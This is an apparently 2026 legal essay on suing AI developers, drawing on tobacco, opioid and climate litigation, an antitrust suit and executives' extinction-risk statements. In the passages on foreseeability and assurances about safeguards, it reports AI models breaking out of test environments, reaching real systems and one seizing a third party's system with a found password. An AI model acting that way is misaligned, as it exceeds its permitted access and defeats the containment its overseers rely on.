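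Courts have more difficulty when a plaintiff wants them to supervise a whole industry. In *Juliana v United States* (2020), young people asked the federal courts to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring them and that the government had contributed to it, but held that judges had no power to design and supervise such a plan. The nonprofits' request is simpler because they mainly want the court to order the companies to stop. Once the companies ask what they must do to start again, the case becomes more like *Juliana*.

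### Delay and foreign developers

An injunction from a court in San Francisco would not bind a developer in Beijing. Reuters reports that the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation partly because it fears falling behind China, and the companies would make the same argument when the court considered the public interest. If foreign developers are less careful, a freeze might let them take the lead and put everyone in more danger.

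Suppose the five companies create a 1.5% chance of catastrophe over the next two years and developers abroad create another 0.5%, for a total of roughly 2%. If a freeze removed the first risk and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 0.5%. If foreign developers hurried to take the lead and tripled their risk, the total would be 1.5%, still an improvement. The freeze would stop helping only if the foreign risk quadrupled. No judge could measure these numbers, but the example shows that the answer "others will continue" is incomplete without evidence that the others would become much more dangerous, or that losing the lead would do serious harm in some other way.

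The answer also depends on how long the halt lasts. A three-month halt while an outside expert inspects the companies' containment would give foreign rivals little chance to catch up. A permanent freeze would leave them ample time to do so, and would also delay any medicines or other benefits the next models might bring. California judges can modify an injunction when the facts change, so a court could begin with a short order and extend it only if the companies failed the inspection.

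California law generally requires a private plaintiff, but not a public official, to post security for a temporary injunction. The security pays for the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a halt cost the five companies $1 billion a month, security for a year would be $12 billion, which four nonprofits could not raise. Judges have some discretion over the amount, but unless the nonprofits persuade one to set it very low, they may have to wait for a trial while the companies keep building.

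### The antitrust suit

The nonprofits want a court to slow the companies down, but some customers are suing the companies for allegedly agreeing to do so. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slower development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

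The subscribers argue that rivals may not agree to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", because customers would get less for their money. The title of Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes the central phrase of the alleged deal. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies govern its safety.

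Plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day may only share an opinion, and under *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007) similar behaviour by rivals is not enough by itself to show an agreement. Good intentions may do little to protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. Amodei recognised this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one.

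The subscribers will probably have less trouble with standing than Hunt did. A customer who pays $20 a month for a service worth $18 loses $2 a month, which is a concrete and personal injury, but a risk of being killed along with everyone else may not be concrete or personal.

A court-ordered halt would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a judge has not made a deal with its rivals. A settlement would be riskier for the companies, because if all five agreed with the nonprofits to stop building stronger models, the subscribers could attack the settlement as the very agreement they are suing over.

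## Internal documents in tobacco, opioid and climate cases

The nonprofits that want to freeze AI development rely heavily on AI companies' statements about their own technology. Plaintiffs have used companies' statements against them with great success in suits over cigarettes and opioid painkillers, and are now trying to do the same in suits over climate change. In those industries, the most useful statements were private and contradicted what executives told the public.

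American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The rule exempts party admissions, which are a party's own statements that its opponent uses against it. An employee's memo about her own work usually counts as the company's statement, so a plaintiff can show jurors a company chemist's report from the 1960s even after the chemist has died.

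### Tobacco

For four decades, smokers who sued cigarette makers almost always lost. The companies' lawyers argued both that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer and that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's files. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 of the pages from a sender who called himself "Mr. Butts". They included a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel wrote that Brown & Williamson was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Weeks before Glantz received the papers, the company's chief executive and the heads of six other tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.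 Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back and lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

Minnesota obtained far more by suing the tobacco industry in August 1994, together with the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents, the companies produced more than 30 million pages but withheld many of the most damaging ones, claiming that they were confidential legal advice. The privilege for legal advice does not protect a client who uses a lawyer's help to commit fraud, and the judge relied on this exception to order the release of about 39,000 documents.

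The state sued to recover its own costs of treating sick smokers, mainly under consumer protection and antitrust law. This made it harder for the companies to blame smokers' choices. The trial began in January 1998. In May, just before the jury was due to deliberate, the companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. They also agreed to keep the documents open to the public.

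Three other states had already settled, and the remaining 46 settled that November through the Master Settlement Agreement. The largest cigarette makers promised them about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. On the day of the deal, the two biggest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for much of it. Higher prices also persuade some people to quit, which may have been the agreement's main health benefit. Because the companies settled, no jury decided what the documents proved.

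In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the cigarette companies in a case the government brought in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress wrote that law with organised crime in mind, but it also covers a pattern of mail and wire fraud. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The government traced the fraud to 1953, when the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public fears about smoking. In January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country, and for more than forty years it maintained that the link with cancer was an open question.

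The documents mattered most for proving intent to defraud. On appeal, the companies argued that Kessler had combined what their scientists knew with what their executives said, without finding that any one person had lied. The appeals judges also doubted that a court could build a "collective intent" in this way, but they upheld her ruling because the evidence supported a narrower inference:

1. The company's research shows that smoking is addictive.
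2. People inside the company accept this in their memos.
3. A senior executive then says in public that smoking is not addictive.

A court may infer from these facts that the executive knew the truth, even if nobody can show that he read a particular memo. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough. This reasoning eases the "many hands" problem, which makes it hard to find a guilty mind inside a large company. Some of the evidence was more direct. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had given him information to the contrary.

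The government did not have to prove that anyone had bought a cigarette because of the lies. The D.C. Circuit said the fraud statutes punish "the racketeering scheme, not its success". In principle, then, a government could win such a case before the product had hurt anybody. But Kessler rejected the government's main allegation about cigarette design, which was that the companies had deliberately chosen not to make feasible, less hazardous cigarettes.

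RICO lets judges act only to prevent future violations, and an appeals court had already barred the government from seizing the companies' past profits. The government instead asked for $130 billion, mostly to help smokers quit, and later cut this to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler rejected the reduced request. She banned labels such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five topics, including addiction and secondhand smoke, but she did not limit how many cigarettes they could sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the ruling largely a moral victory.

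Even the corrective statements came late. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts that they ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. Signs did not go up in shops until October 2023 because the industry fought them in court for 16 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

Kessler exempted one cigarette maker, Liggett, from the injunction because she concluded that it was unlikely to commit more fraud. Liggett had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs and helped the government's cases against its rivals.

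### Opioids

Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Its sales representatives told doctors that the slow-release pill was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids. Federal prosecutors obtained the company's records, including the representatives' notes of their visits to doctors, and in 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

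Misbranding a drug, which includes selling it with misleading claims, is ordinarily a misdemeanour. It becomes a felony if the seller intended to defraud or mislead, and Purdue's internal records helped prosecutors establish that intent. Three executives pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour, which a responsible manager can commit without knowing about the false claims. Purdue and the executives paid about $635 million, and the company continued to sell OxyContin.

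Most of the evidence stayed hidden from the public for another decade. When Purdue settled with Kentucky in 2015 for $24 million, the state agreed to destroy its copies of the company's documents. Some documents remained under seal in a courthouse, and STAT, a health news site, fought until 2019 to have them unsealed. That year a judge also let Massachusetts publish a complaint that quoted Purdue's emails at length. In a 2001 email that showed he knew about the abuse, Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president, wrote that the company should "hammer on the abusers in every way possible".

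The consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" its sales. Documents from Purdue's bankruptcy case showed that in 2017 McKinsey consultants also suggested paying distributors a rebate for each overdose among people who took the pills they sold. In 2021 McKinsey paid $573 million to settle with most states and agreed to make its opioid documents public. In December 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to resolve a federal criminal investigation. Martin Elling, a former senior partner, pleaded guilty to destroying records and received six months in prison. Prosecutors probably found that charge easier to prove than a crime based on the advice itself.

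Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, this time to conspiring to defraud the United States and violate the anti-kickback law, according to the Partnership to End Addiction. It admitted falsely telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep its pills off the black market, according to AM 920 The Answer's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. It also admitted paying doctors, through a speakers' programme, to prescribe its drugs. Prosecutors charged none of its owners or employees in that case.

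A judge accepted Purdue Pharma's criminal plea on 28 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge*, 2026). The Justice Department will collect only $225 million of the $5.5 billion in penalties, about 4%, to leave more money for Purdue's creditors, mainly state and local governments (KTVU, *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal*, 2026). A wider $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May, and Knoa Pharma, a new company with a public health mission, took over Purdue's business. The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion that day and Purdue paid $900 million (KTVU, *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*). The family will pay the rest over several years.

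The Sackler family took about $11 billion out of Purdue in the decade or so before it went bankrupt, some of it to pay taxes. This worsens the problem Shavell described, because owners can take money out of a firm once they expect lawsuits.

*CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (Richer, 2026) reports that drug makers, wholesalers, pharmacies and other companies have agreed to pay American governments more than $50 billion over the past decade. CVS, a pharmacy chain, admitted no wrongdoing. Financial Radars' *Purdue Pharma to Dissolve as Part of Massive Settlement* links the opioid epidemic to more than 900,000 American deaths since 1999, so the settlements come to about $56,000 per death. Federal agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when they write safety rules. Many of the dead took heroin or illegally made fentanyl, and the companies were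 not responsible for every death. But even if they caused only one in ten, the settlements would still come to less than 5% of $13 million for each death they caused.

Governments spent about $3.7 billion of opioid settlement money last year, some of it on things other than preventing overdoses (Pattani 2026, *Local Governments Are Winning Opioid Settlements. How Do They Spend the Money?*).

### Climate

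In 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published stories based on old Exxon papers they had found in archives or obtained from former employees. Exxon's scientists had been warning managers since 1977 that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet dangerously. A 1988 memo set out a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Science, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by its employees, and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them. Exxon's scientists had modelled 12 of the projections, often with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research. The researchers counted a projection as accurate if its trend matched the warming that followed to within the statistical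 margin of error.

They made this comparison in two ways, first using warming per decade and then using warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases. The second test keeps a sound climate model from failing because of a wrong guess about future emissions. The headline range of 63 to 83% comes from combining these two tests with two ways of counting.

| What they counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate after adjusting for emissions |
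|---|---|---|
| 16 separate projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade. Independent scientists of the period predicted 0.19°C.

The test is fairly lenient because a projection with a wide margin of error passes more easily. Two of the researchers have also given expert help to plaintiffs in climate suits, though anyone can repeat their calculations. The contrast with the company's public statements does not depend on the exact percentage. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's scientists had projected a difference of 1.3°C in 1982.

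A lawsuit depends less on whether the forecasts came true than on whether executives believed them when they told the public otherwise. The match with independent research helps plaintiffs because it shows that managers could not reasonably ignore Exxon's scientists as outliers. It also helps the company argue that the forecasts were not secret, since academics were publishing much the same figures and five of the 12 documents were themselves published papers.

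New York's attorney general began investigating Exxon in 2015, but the case that went to trial in 2019 concerned what Exxon had told investors about the "proxy cost" of carbon, a figure it used to account for future climate regulation, rather than the company's early research. The state sued under the Martin Act, a New York securities law that does not require proof of intent, and argued that Exxon used lower figures internally than the ones it published. Exxon answered that the two sets of figures served different purposes, one for forecasting energy demand and the other for judging individual projects.

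Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for Exxon in December 2019. He found that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor, and noted that it had called no investor who claimed to have been misled. He added that this was a securities fraud case, not a climate change case. Exxon's internal memos about warming were of little help to the state because they did not contradict the statements it was suing over.

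The memos are more relevant to Honolulu's 2020 suit against Exxon, Chevron, Shell, Sunoco and other companies, which alleges that they deceived the public about the dangers of their products and so added to the flooding and erosion the city now has to pay for. Hawaii's supreme court let the case proceed in 2023 because, in its view, the suit "does not seek to regulate emissions or curb energy production". The US Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2025. The state of Hawaii filed a similar suit that May, relying on the 2023 ruling, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *United States v. State of Hawaii* (2026).

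No court has yet decided in either case whether the companies deceived anyone. The federal government tried and failed to block suits by Hawaii and Michigan, then sued Minnesota in May 2026 over a similar case, according to Jones Day. Maryland's supreme court has held that federal law bars such claims, and the US Supreme Court may soon reach the same conclusion in *Suncor v Boulder County*.

If the suits survive, the hardest element will be causation. The plaintiffs have to show what the deception added to the damage, which is much less than what fossil fuels did. Suppose that rising seas cost Honolulu $1 billion, that the defendants' products caused 20% of the warming, and that people would have burned 10% less of those products had the companies been honest. The deception would then account for

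$1 billion × 20% × 10% = $20 million.

The last percentage is close to guesswork. Climate scientists have publicly warned governments since at least the 1980s, and most countries have kept burning fossil fuels.

### Why deception was easier to prove than the hazard

When plaintiffs sue over the hazard itself, the court must decide whether the product does more harm than good and whether the defendant's share of it hurt them. The defendant can reply that customers wanted the product and that the law allowed it. Oklahoma's supreme court accepted arguments like these when it threw out the opioid nuisance judgment. Plaintiffs who sue over deception must show that the defendant made a false statement on an important subject and, usually, knew it was false. Internal documents can prove that knowledge almost by themselves. Even the lead paint ruling, a rare success for nuisance law, depended on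 evidence of what the companies knew when they promoted the paint.

The comparison is rough because most of the money came from settlements that covered many claims, and nobody can say which claims most influenced the companies' decisions to settle. New York's loss also shows that a deception claim fails if the documents do not contradict the statement at issue.

Deception claims lead to weaker orders, because a company told to stop lying about its product can obey by telling the truth and selling as much as before. Hawaii's supreme court let Honolulu sue partly because such claims would not limit sales. Honest warnings may persuade customers to protect themselves, as many smokers did by quitting, but they do much less for people who never chose to take the risk, such as someone whose house floods.

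In all three industries, the harm had begun before the documents made any difference in court. Cigarette executives planned their campaign in 1953 and settled with the states in 1998. Purdue's first guilty plea came 11 years after it launched OxyContin. Exxon's scientists warned their managers in 1977, and the company has yet to lose a trial over what it told the public. Part of the reason is that plaintiffs get internal documents through discovery, which requires a lawsuit, and most plaintiffs cannot sue until they have an injury. An attorney general can subpoena documents earlier, and a whistleblower or a reporter can also disclose them earlier.

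The other reason is that a company's knowledge of a danger is hard to prove while the science is unsettled. In 1954, a cigarette executive who called the link with cancer unproven could still find respectable scientists who agreed. By the 1980s, an executive who said the same could not, and his own researchers' memos made the statement look like fraud. When qualified experts still disagree about a danger, an employee's warning may show only that the company had heard one side.

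These cases can also make internal warnings look more reliable than they are, because lawyers and historians search the files of companies whose products turned out to be deadly. If employees at a hundred companies write memos predicting disaster and only one disaster happens, the memo that predicted it becomes famous and few people read the other ninety-nine. A judge who sees such a memo before any harm has occurred cannot tell from the memo alone whether its prediction is correct.

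## Whether admitting extinction risk creates liability

Several heads of AI companies have said publicly, some of them more than a decade ago, that the technology they are building might destroy humanity. Cigarette makers hid what their scientists had told them, but plaintiffs can quote these executives without a leak or a subpoena. The statements are very good evidence of what the executives believed but weaker evidence that the disaster will happen, and making them is not unlawful.

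### What the companies have said

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits that want to freeze AI development collected many of these statements in their complaint. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

| Date | Who | Statement | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Personal blog |
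| 2015 | Altman | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Public remark |
| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and others | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | One-sentence open statement |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity" | Safety paper |
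| September 2025 | Amodei | A roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" | Press report |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | A risk of more than 10% within a decade that AI kills all humans | Public comment |
| By September 2026 | Current and former OpenAI employees | A "meaningful risk" of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term" | Quoted in two states' court papers |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Share registration |

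Some of these statements are weaker than they look in a complaint. Altman made both of his 2015 remarks before OpenAI existed. Its founders announced the company that December. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could include disasters that leave most people alive, although Nolan reports his range as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Google DeepMind gives the destruction of humanity as an example of severe harm but assigns it no probability.

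Anthropic's wording is the most careful. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, appeared on 26 October, and the company amended it on 10 November. In the key sentence, which Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about existential risk from AI "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards". Strictly, Anthropic admits only that people are worried, and it makes the danger depend on missing safeguards. But a plaintiff's lawyer would read that sentence to a jury together with another passage, in which Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures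 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Nearly all of this is public. Even the OpenAI employees' warning was public before California quoted it, because Florida had quoted much the same words seven weeks earlier.

Few internal documents about danger have become public so far. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The best-known private record is the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had to read from it to a jury in May 2026 in Elon Musk's suit against the company. The Florida Attorney General quotes an entry about turning the nonprofit into a business: "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The entry is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew about the danger. If the new suits reach discovery, the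 plaintiffs will look for more specific evidence, such as a message warning managers before July that the test environment would fail.

### How a court would treat the statements

A party's statement can count as a party admission even if it concedes nothing and the speaker had no first-hand knowledge of the subject. A plaintiff could therefore show jurors Amodei's 25% estimate even though it is a guess, while a judge might bar the plaintiff's own expert from offering a figure that wasn't based on any method.

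Most courts also count an employee's statements about her own job as the company's. California's rule is narrower. The company must have authorised the speaker to talk about the subject on its behalf, and judges infer that authority mostly for senior people. This matters because Bonta and the nonprofits both sued in San Francisco's state court. Amodei's statements about AI would count as Anthropic's there, and Hubinger's might, since he runs the relevant team. His colleague Samuel Marks said publicly that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction". He was speaking in a personal capacity, so a California judge might well exclude his remark as hearsay. Former employees' warnings generally do not count as the company's own statements under either rule.

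A plaintiff can get around this by offering a warning only to prove that managers had heard it. Jurors may then use the warning as evidence of what the company knew, but not as evidence that it was correct.

Each statement also counts only against the company responsible for it. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" and that humanity must keep control of it. The nonprofits cannot use Altman's much stronger words against Meta. Defendants can insist that jurors hear the rest of a quotation. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described a combination of AI traits as "a recipe for existential danger" but wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively, according to City AM's *Anthropic chief*.

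Courts also distinguish facts from opinions. Whether OpenAI's agents left their test environment is a question of fact. Amodei's 25% figure is an opinion, because nobody can check whether it is the right probability for a future event. A plaintiff who needs to prove knowledge can still use it to prove what Amodei believes.

When the plaintiff alleges deception, opinions are harder to use because they are rarely false. The leading case, *Omnicare v Laborers District Council* (2015), concerned opinions in a share registration. The Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that contradict what a reasonable reader would assume. For example, "We believe this model is safe to release" would be misleading if the developer had not tested the model, because readers would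 assume that it had.

### Foreseeability, recklessness and warnings

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened. A company that has warned about rogue AI for years will struggle to argue that a rogue agent was unforeseeable. But a lawsuit requires survivors, so it will concern a harm smaller than extinction, and narrower warnings will be more useful to the plaintiff. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes one such warning in the company's registration statement. Four Anthropic models broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because an error had left the test connected to the internet. One found a password and took control of a third party's system. If another Anthropic model takes control of a hospital's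 system in the same way, the victims' lawyers will cite that disclosure before any warning about extinction.

Recklessness requires more, because the defendant must have known of a serious risk and taken it without good reason. A plaintiff who wants punitive damages in California must prove "conscious disregard" of other people's safety by clear and convincing evidence, and must trace it to a senior manager. Plaintiffs usually have to infer what executives knew from memos, but the chief executives of AI companies have acknowledged the risk of extinction publicly. Florida is already trying to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", though its complaint is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users.

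The main difference from tobacco is that some AI executives discuss the danger publicly, so a plaintiff cannot easily accuse their companies of concealing it. When Judge Kessler ruled against the cigarette makers, she exempted Liggett from her order partly because it had admitted that smoking causes cancer. But the same candour makes a recklessness claim easier, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot say that he never considered the risk. Cigarette executives could at least claim to think their product was harmless.

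The companies also cannot easily disown the warnings. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. If an executive told a jury that he had been exaggerating, he would weaken the claim of recklessness, but investors and officials who had relied on his warnings might then say that he had misled them.

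However, recklessness requires disregarding a risk as well as knowing about it. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst in a rear collision. Ford's managers knew this from crash tests and decided against fixes that cost a few dollars at most. An AI developer that skips monitoring to save time is in a similar position. A developer that spends heavily on safety and pauses training when its controls look weak can say that it took the risk seriously, even if it did not eliminate it. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft.

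The hardest case is a developer that has taken every known precaution except stopping and still thinks there is a 10% chance of killing everyone. Most people would consider a 10% risk to eight billion strangers unjustifiable whatever the benefits, and the developer's best answer is that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway. Altman argued more broadly to Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and of people having agency. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him when she announced her suit and replied that "we refuse to accept that". His remark would sound callous to a jury, but negligence law also accepts some accidents when preventing them would be too burdensome.

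Failure-to-warn claims are poorly suited to extinction risk. The law requires manufacturers to warn people about dangers so that they can avoid them, but people cannot avoid extinction by declining to use ChatGPT. Companies can also reply that they have warned everybody. The claims work better for ordinary harms. Bird alleges that OpenAI gave users, especially minors, too little warning that its chatbot may offer false medical advice. Florida complains that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping with farms and family businesses do not mention that it makes mistakes. Anthropic also expects such claims, and told investors that courts have yet to decide whether AI is a product or a service. The distinction matters because strict product liability generally does not cover services.

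### What investors can claim

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Securities fraud is a separate claim that requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness.

Under both, the warning about extinction protects Anthropic, because an investor who read it cannot complain that the company hid the risk. This helps explain why companies disclose so many risks. Damages also cover only money lost on the shares, so people who own none would get nothing. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, and buyers could recover no more than that under section 11, even if the shares became worthless.

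Anthropic faces more legal risk on matters of fact. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that warning investors that something could happen may be misleading if it has already happened. Anthropic reduced this risk by disclosing the four escapes. If it knew of a serious escape and left it out, the omission would create much more legal risk than any statement about humanity could.

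Before the filing appeared, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe extinction risk as reputational and regulatory risk. Anthropic discussed those risks in the filing, but it also mentioned existential risk explicitly. It left out Hubinger's estimate, which an investor might call a misleading omission. However, *Omnicare* does not require a company to disclose every view its staff hold, and newspapers had already reported Hubinger's.

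The safety campaigner Max Tegmark makes an accusation closer to those made against tobacco companies. He says that Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction, while telling prospective investors in private that working on it is a "competitive advantage". Even if he is right, the two statements are consistent, because something can be both profitable and extremely dangerous. They would still be powerful evidence of motive in a recklessness case.

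### Assurances about safeguards

A company that admits its technology is dangerous can still deceive people about how well it controls the danger. A developer might tell the public that its models could cause a catastrophe, but that it tests them in sealed environments and staff watch them constantly. If the environments are not sealed and nobody is watching, the honest warning makes the false assurances worse, because it gives listeners more reason to rely on them.

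This is California's theory. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. The other governments make different allegations.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about a chatbot that encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of putting up a façade of safety that included its nonprofit status,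 an age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also mention rogue agents and the Hugging Face attack, but only Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls and age-specific protections, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states have reason to expect a settlement because a similar approach recently won $942 million from Meta. But a settlement about parental controls might do nothing about future models.

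The result will depend heavily on which assurance a state can prove false.

| Assurance | What a state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI, quoted by Florida) | Very hard to disprove, because it is so vague |
| A larger share of computing power will go to safety research (OpenAI) | That OpenAI did not mean it at the time, or misled people about keeping it |
| Tests take place in environments that can contain the models (OpenAI, as California describes it) | That the environments were inadequate when OpenAI made the claim |
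| Its safeguards are among the strongest in the industry (Anthropic) | That several rivals had better ones |

The third is the best one to challenge because a court can compare it with test logs. The fourth could be true even if safeguards across the whole industry were ineffective. Statements about extinction do little to disprove any of them, since a company can honestly think today's chatbot is safe and a model five years from now may not be. Hubinger made this distinction when he said the risk from current models was low.

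The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic but has not accused either company of anything. Curi (2026) broke the news in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The subpoenas went out on the day the eight states sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the agency plans to make executives testify. The request for both incident records and marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies promised with what happened.

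The FTC requires a company that makes a factual claim about its product to have a reasonable basis for the claim at the time. This rule suits disputed risks unusually well. If a developer advertises that its containment is secure, the FTC can win by showing that the developer lacked adequate tests to support the claim, without proving that the containment would fail. Doubt about the risk then hurts the company, as it does under a licensing law, although the company can avoid the rule by making no claim.

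The FTC can also act against an unfair practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, so it need not wait for an accident. But "likely" raises the same difficulty as in *Winter*. The remedy might also be modest, since the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Any order must be specific. In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do.

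### Why belief does not prove danger

Even if a plaintiff proves that Amodei sincerely believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, a judge deciding whether to stop a training run still needs to know whether Amodei is right and whether this run is the dangerous one.

People tend to believe admissions because few of us say damaging things about ourselves unless they are true. That reasoning is weaker for AI companies. A company that warns its product may soon overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product will be extraordinarily capable, and Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. The warnings may still be sincere, since Hubinger and Marks gain little personally by alarming people, and independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio share their fear. But a judge should give more weight to the reasons behind an estimate than to the job title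 of the person who made it.

The estimates also cover the whole industry over many years. Take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% over ten years, and suppose that five companies each carry out 20 large training runs a year, or 1,000 in total. If every run were equally dangerous, the risk *p* of each would satisfy

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9,

which makes *p* about 1 in 9,500. That is still more than 800,000 expected deaths per run, but no judge would call the harm from any one run likely. The runs are not equally dangerous either. Hubinger's worry is superintelligence that emerges once AI systems help to build their successors, so nearly all the risk may lie in a few future runs that his estimate does not identify.

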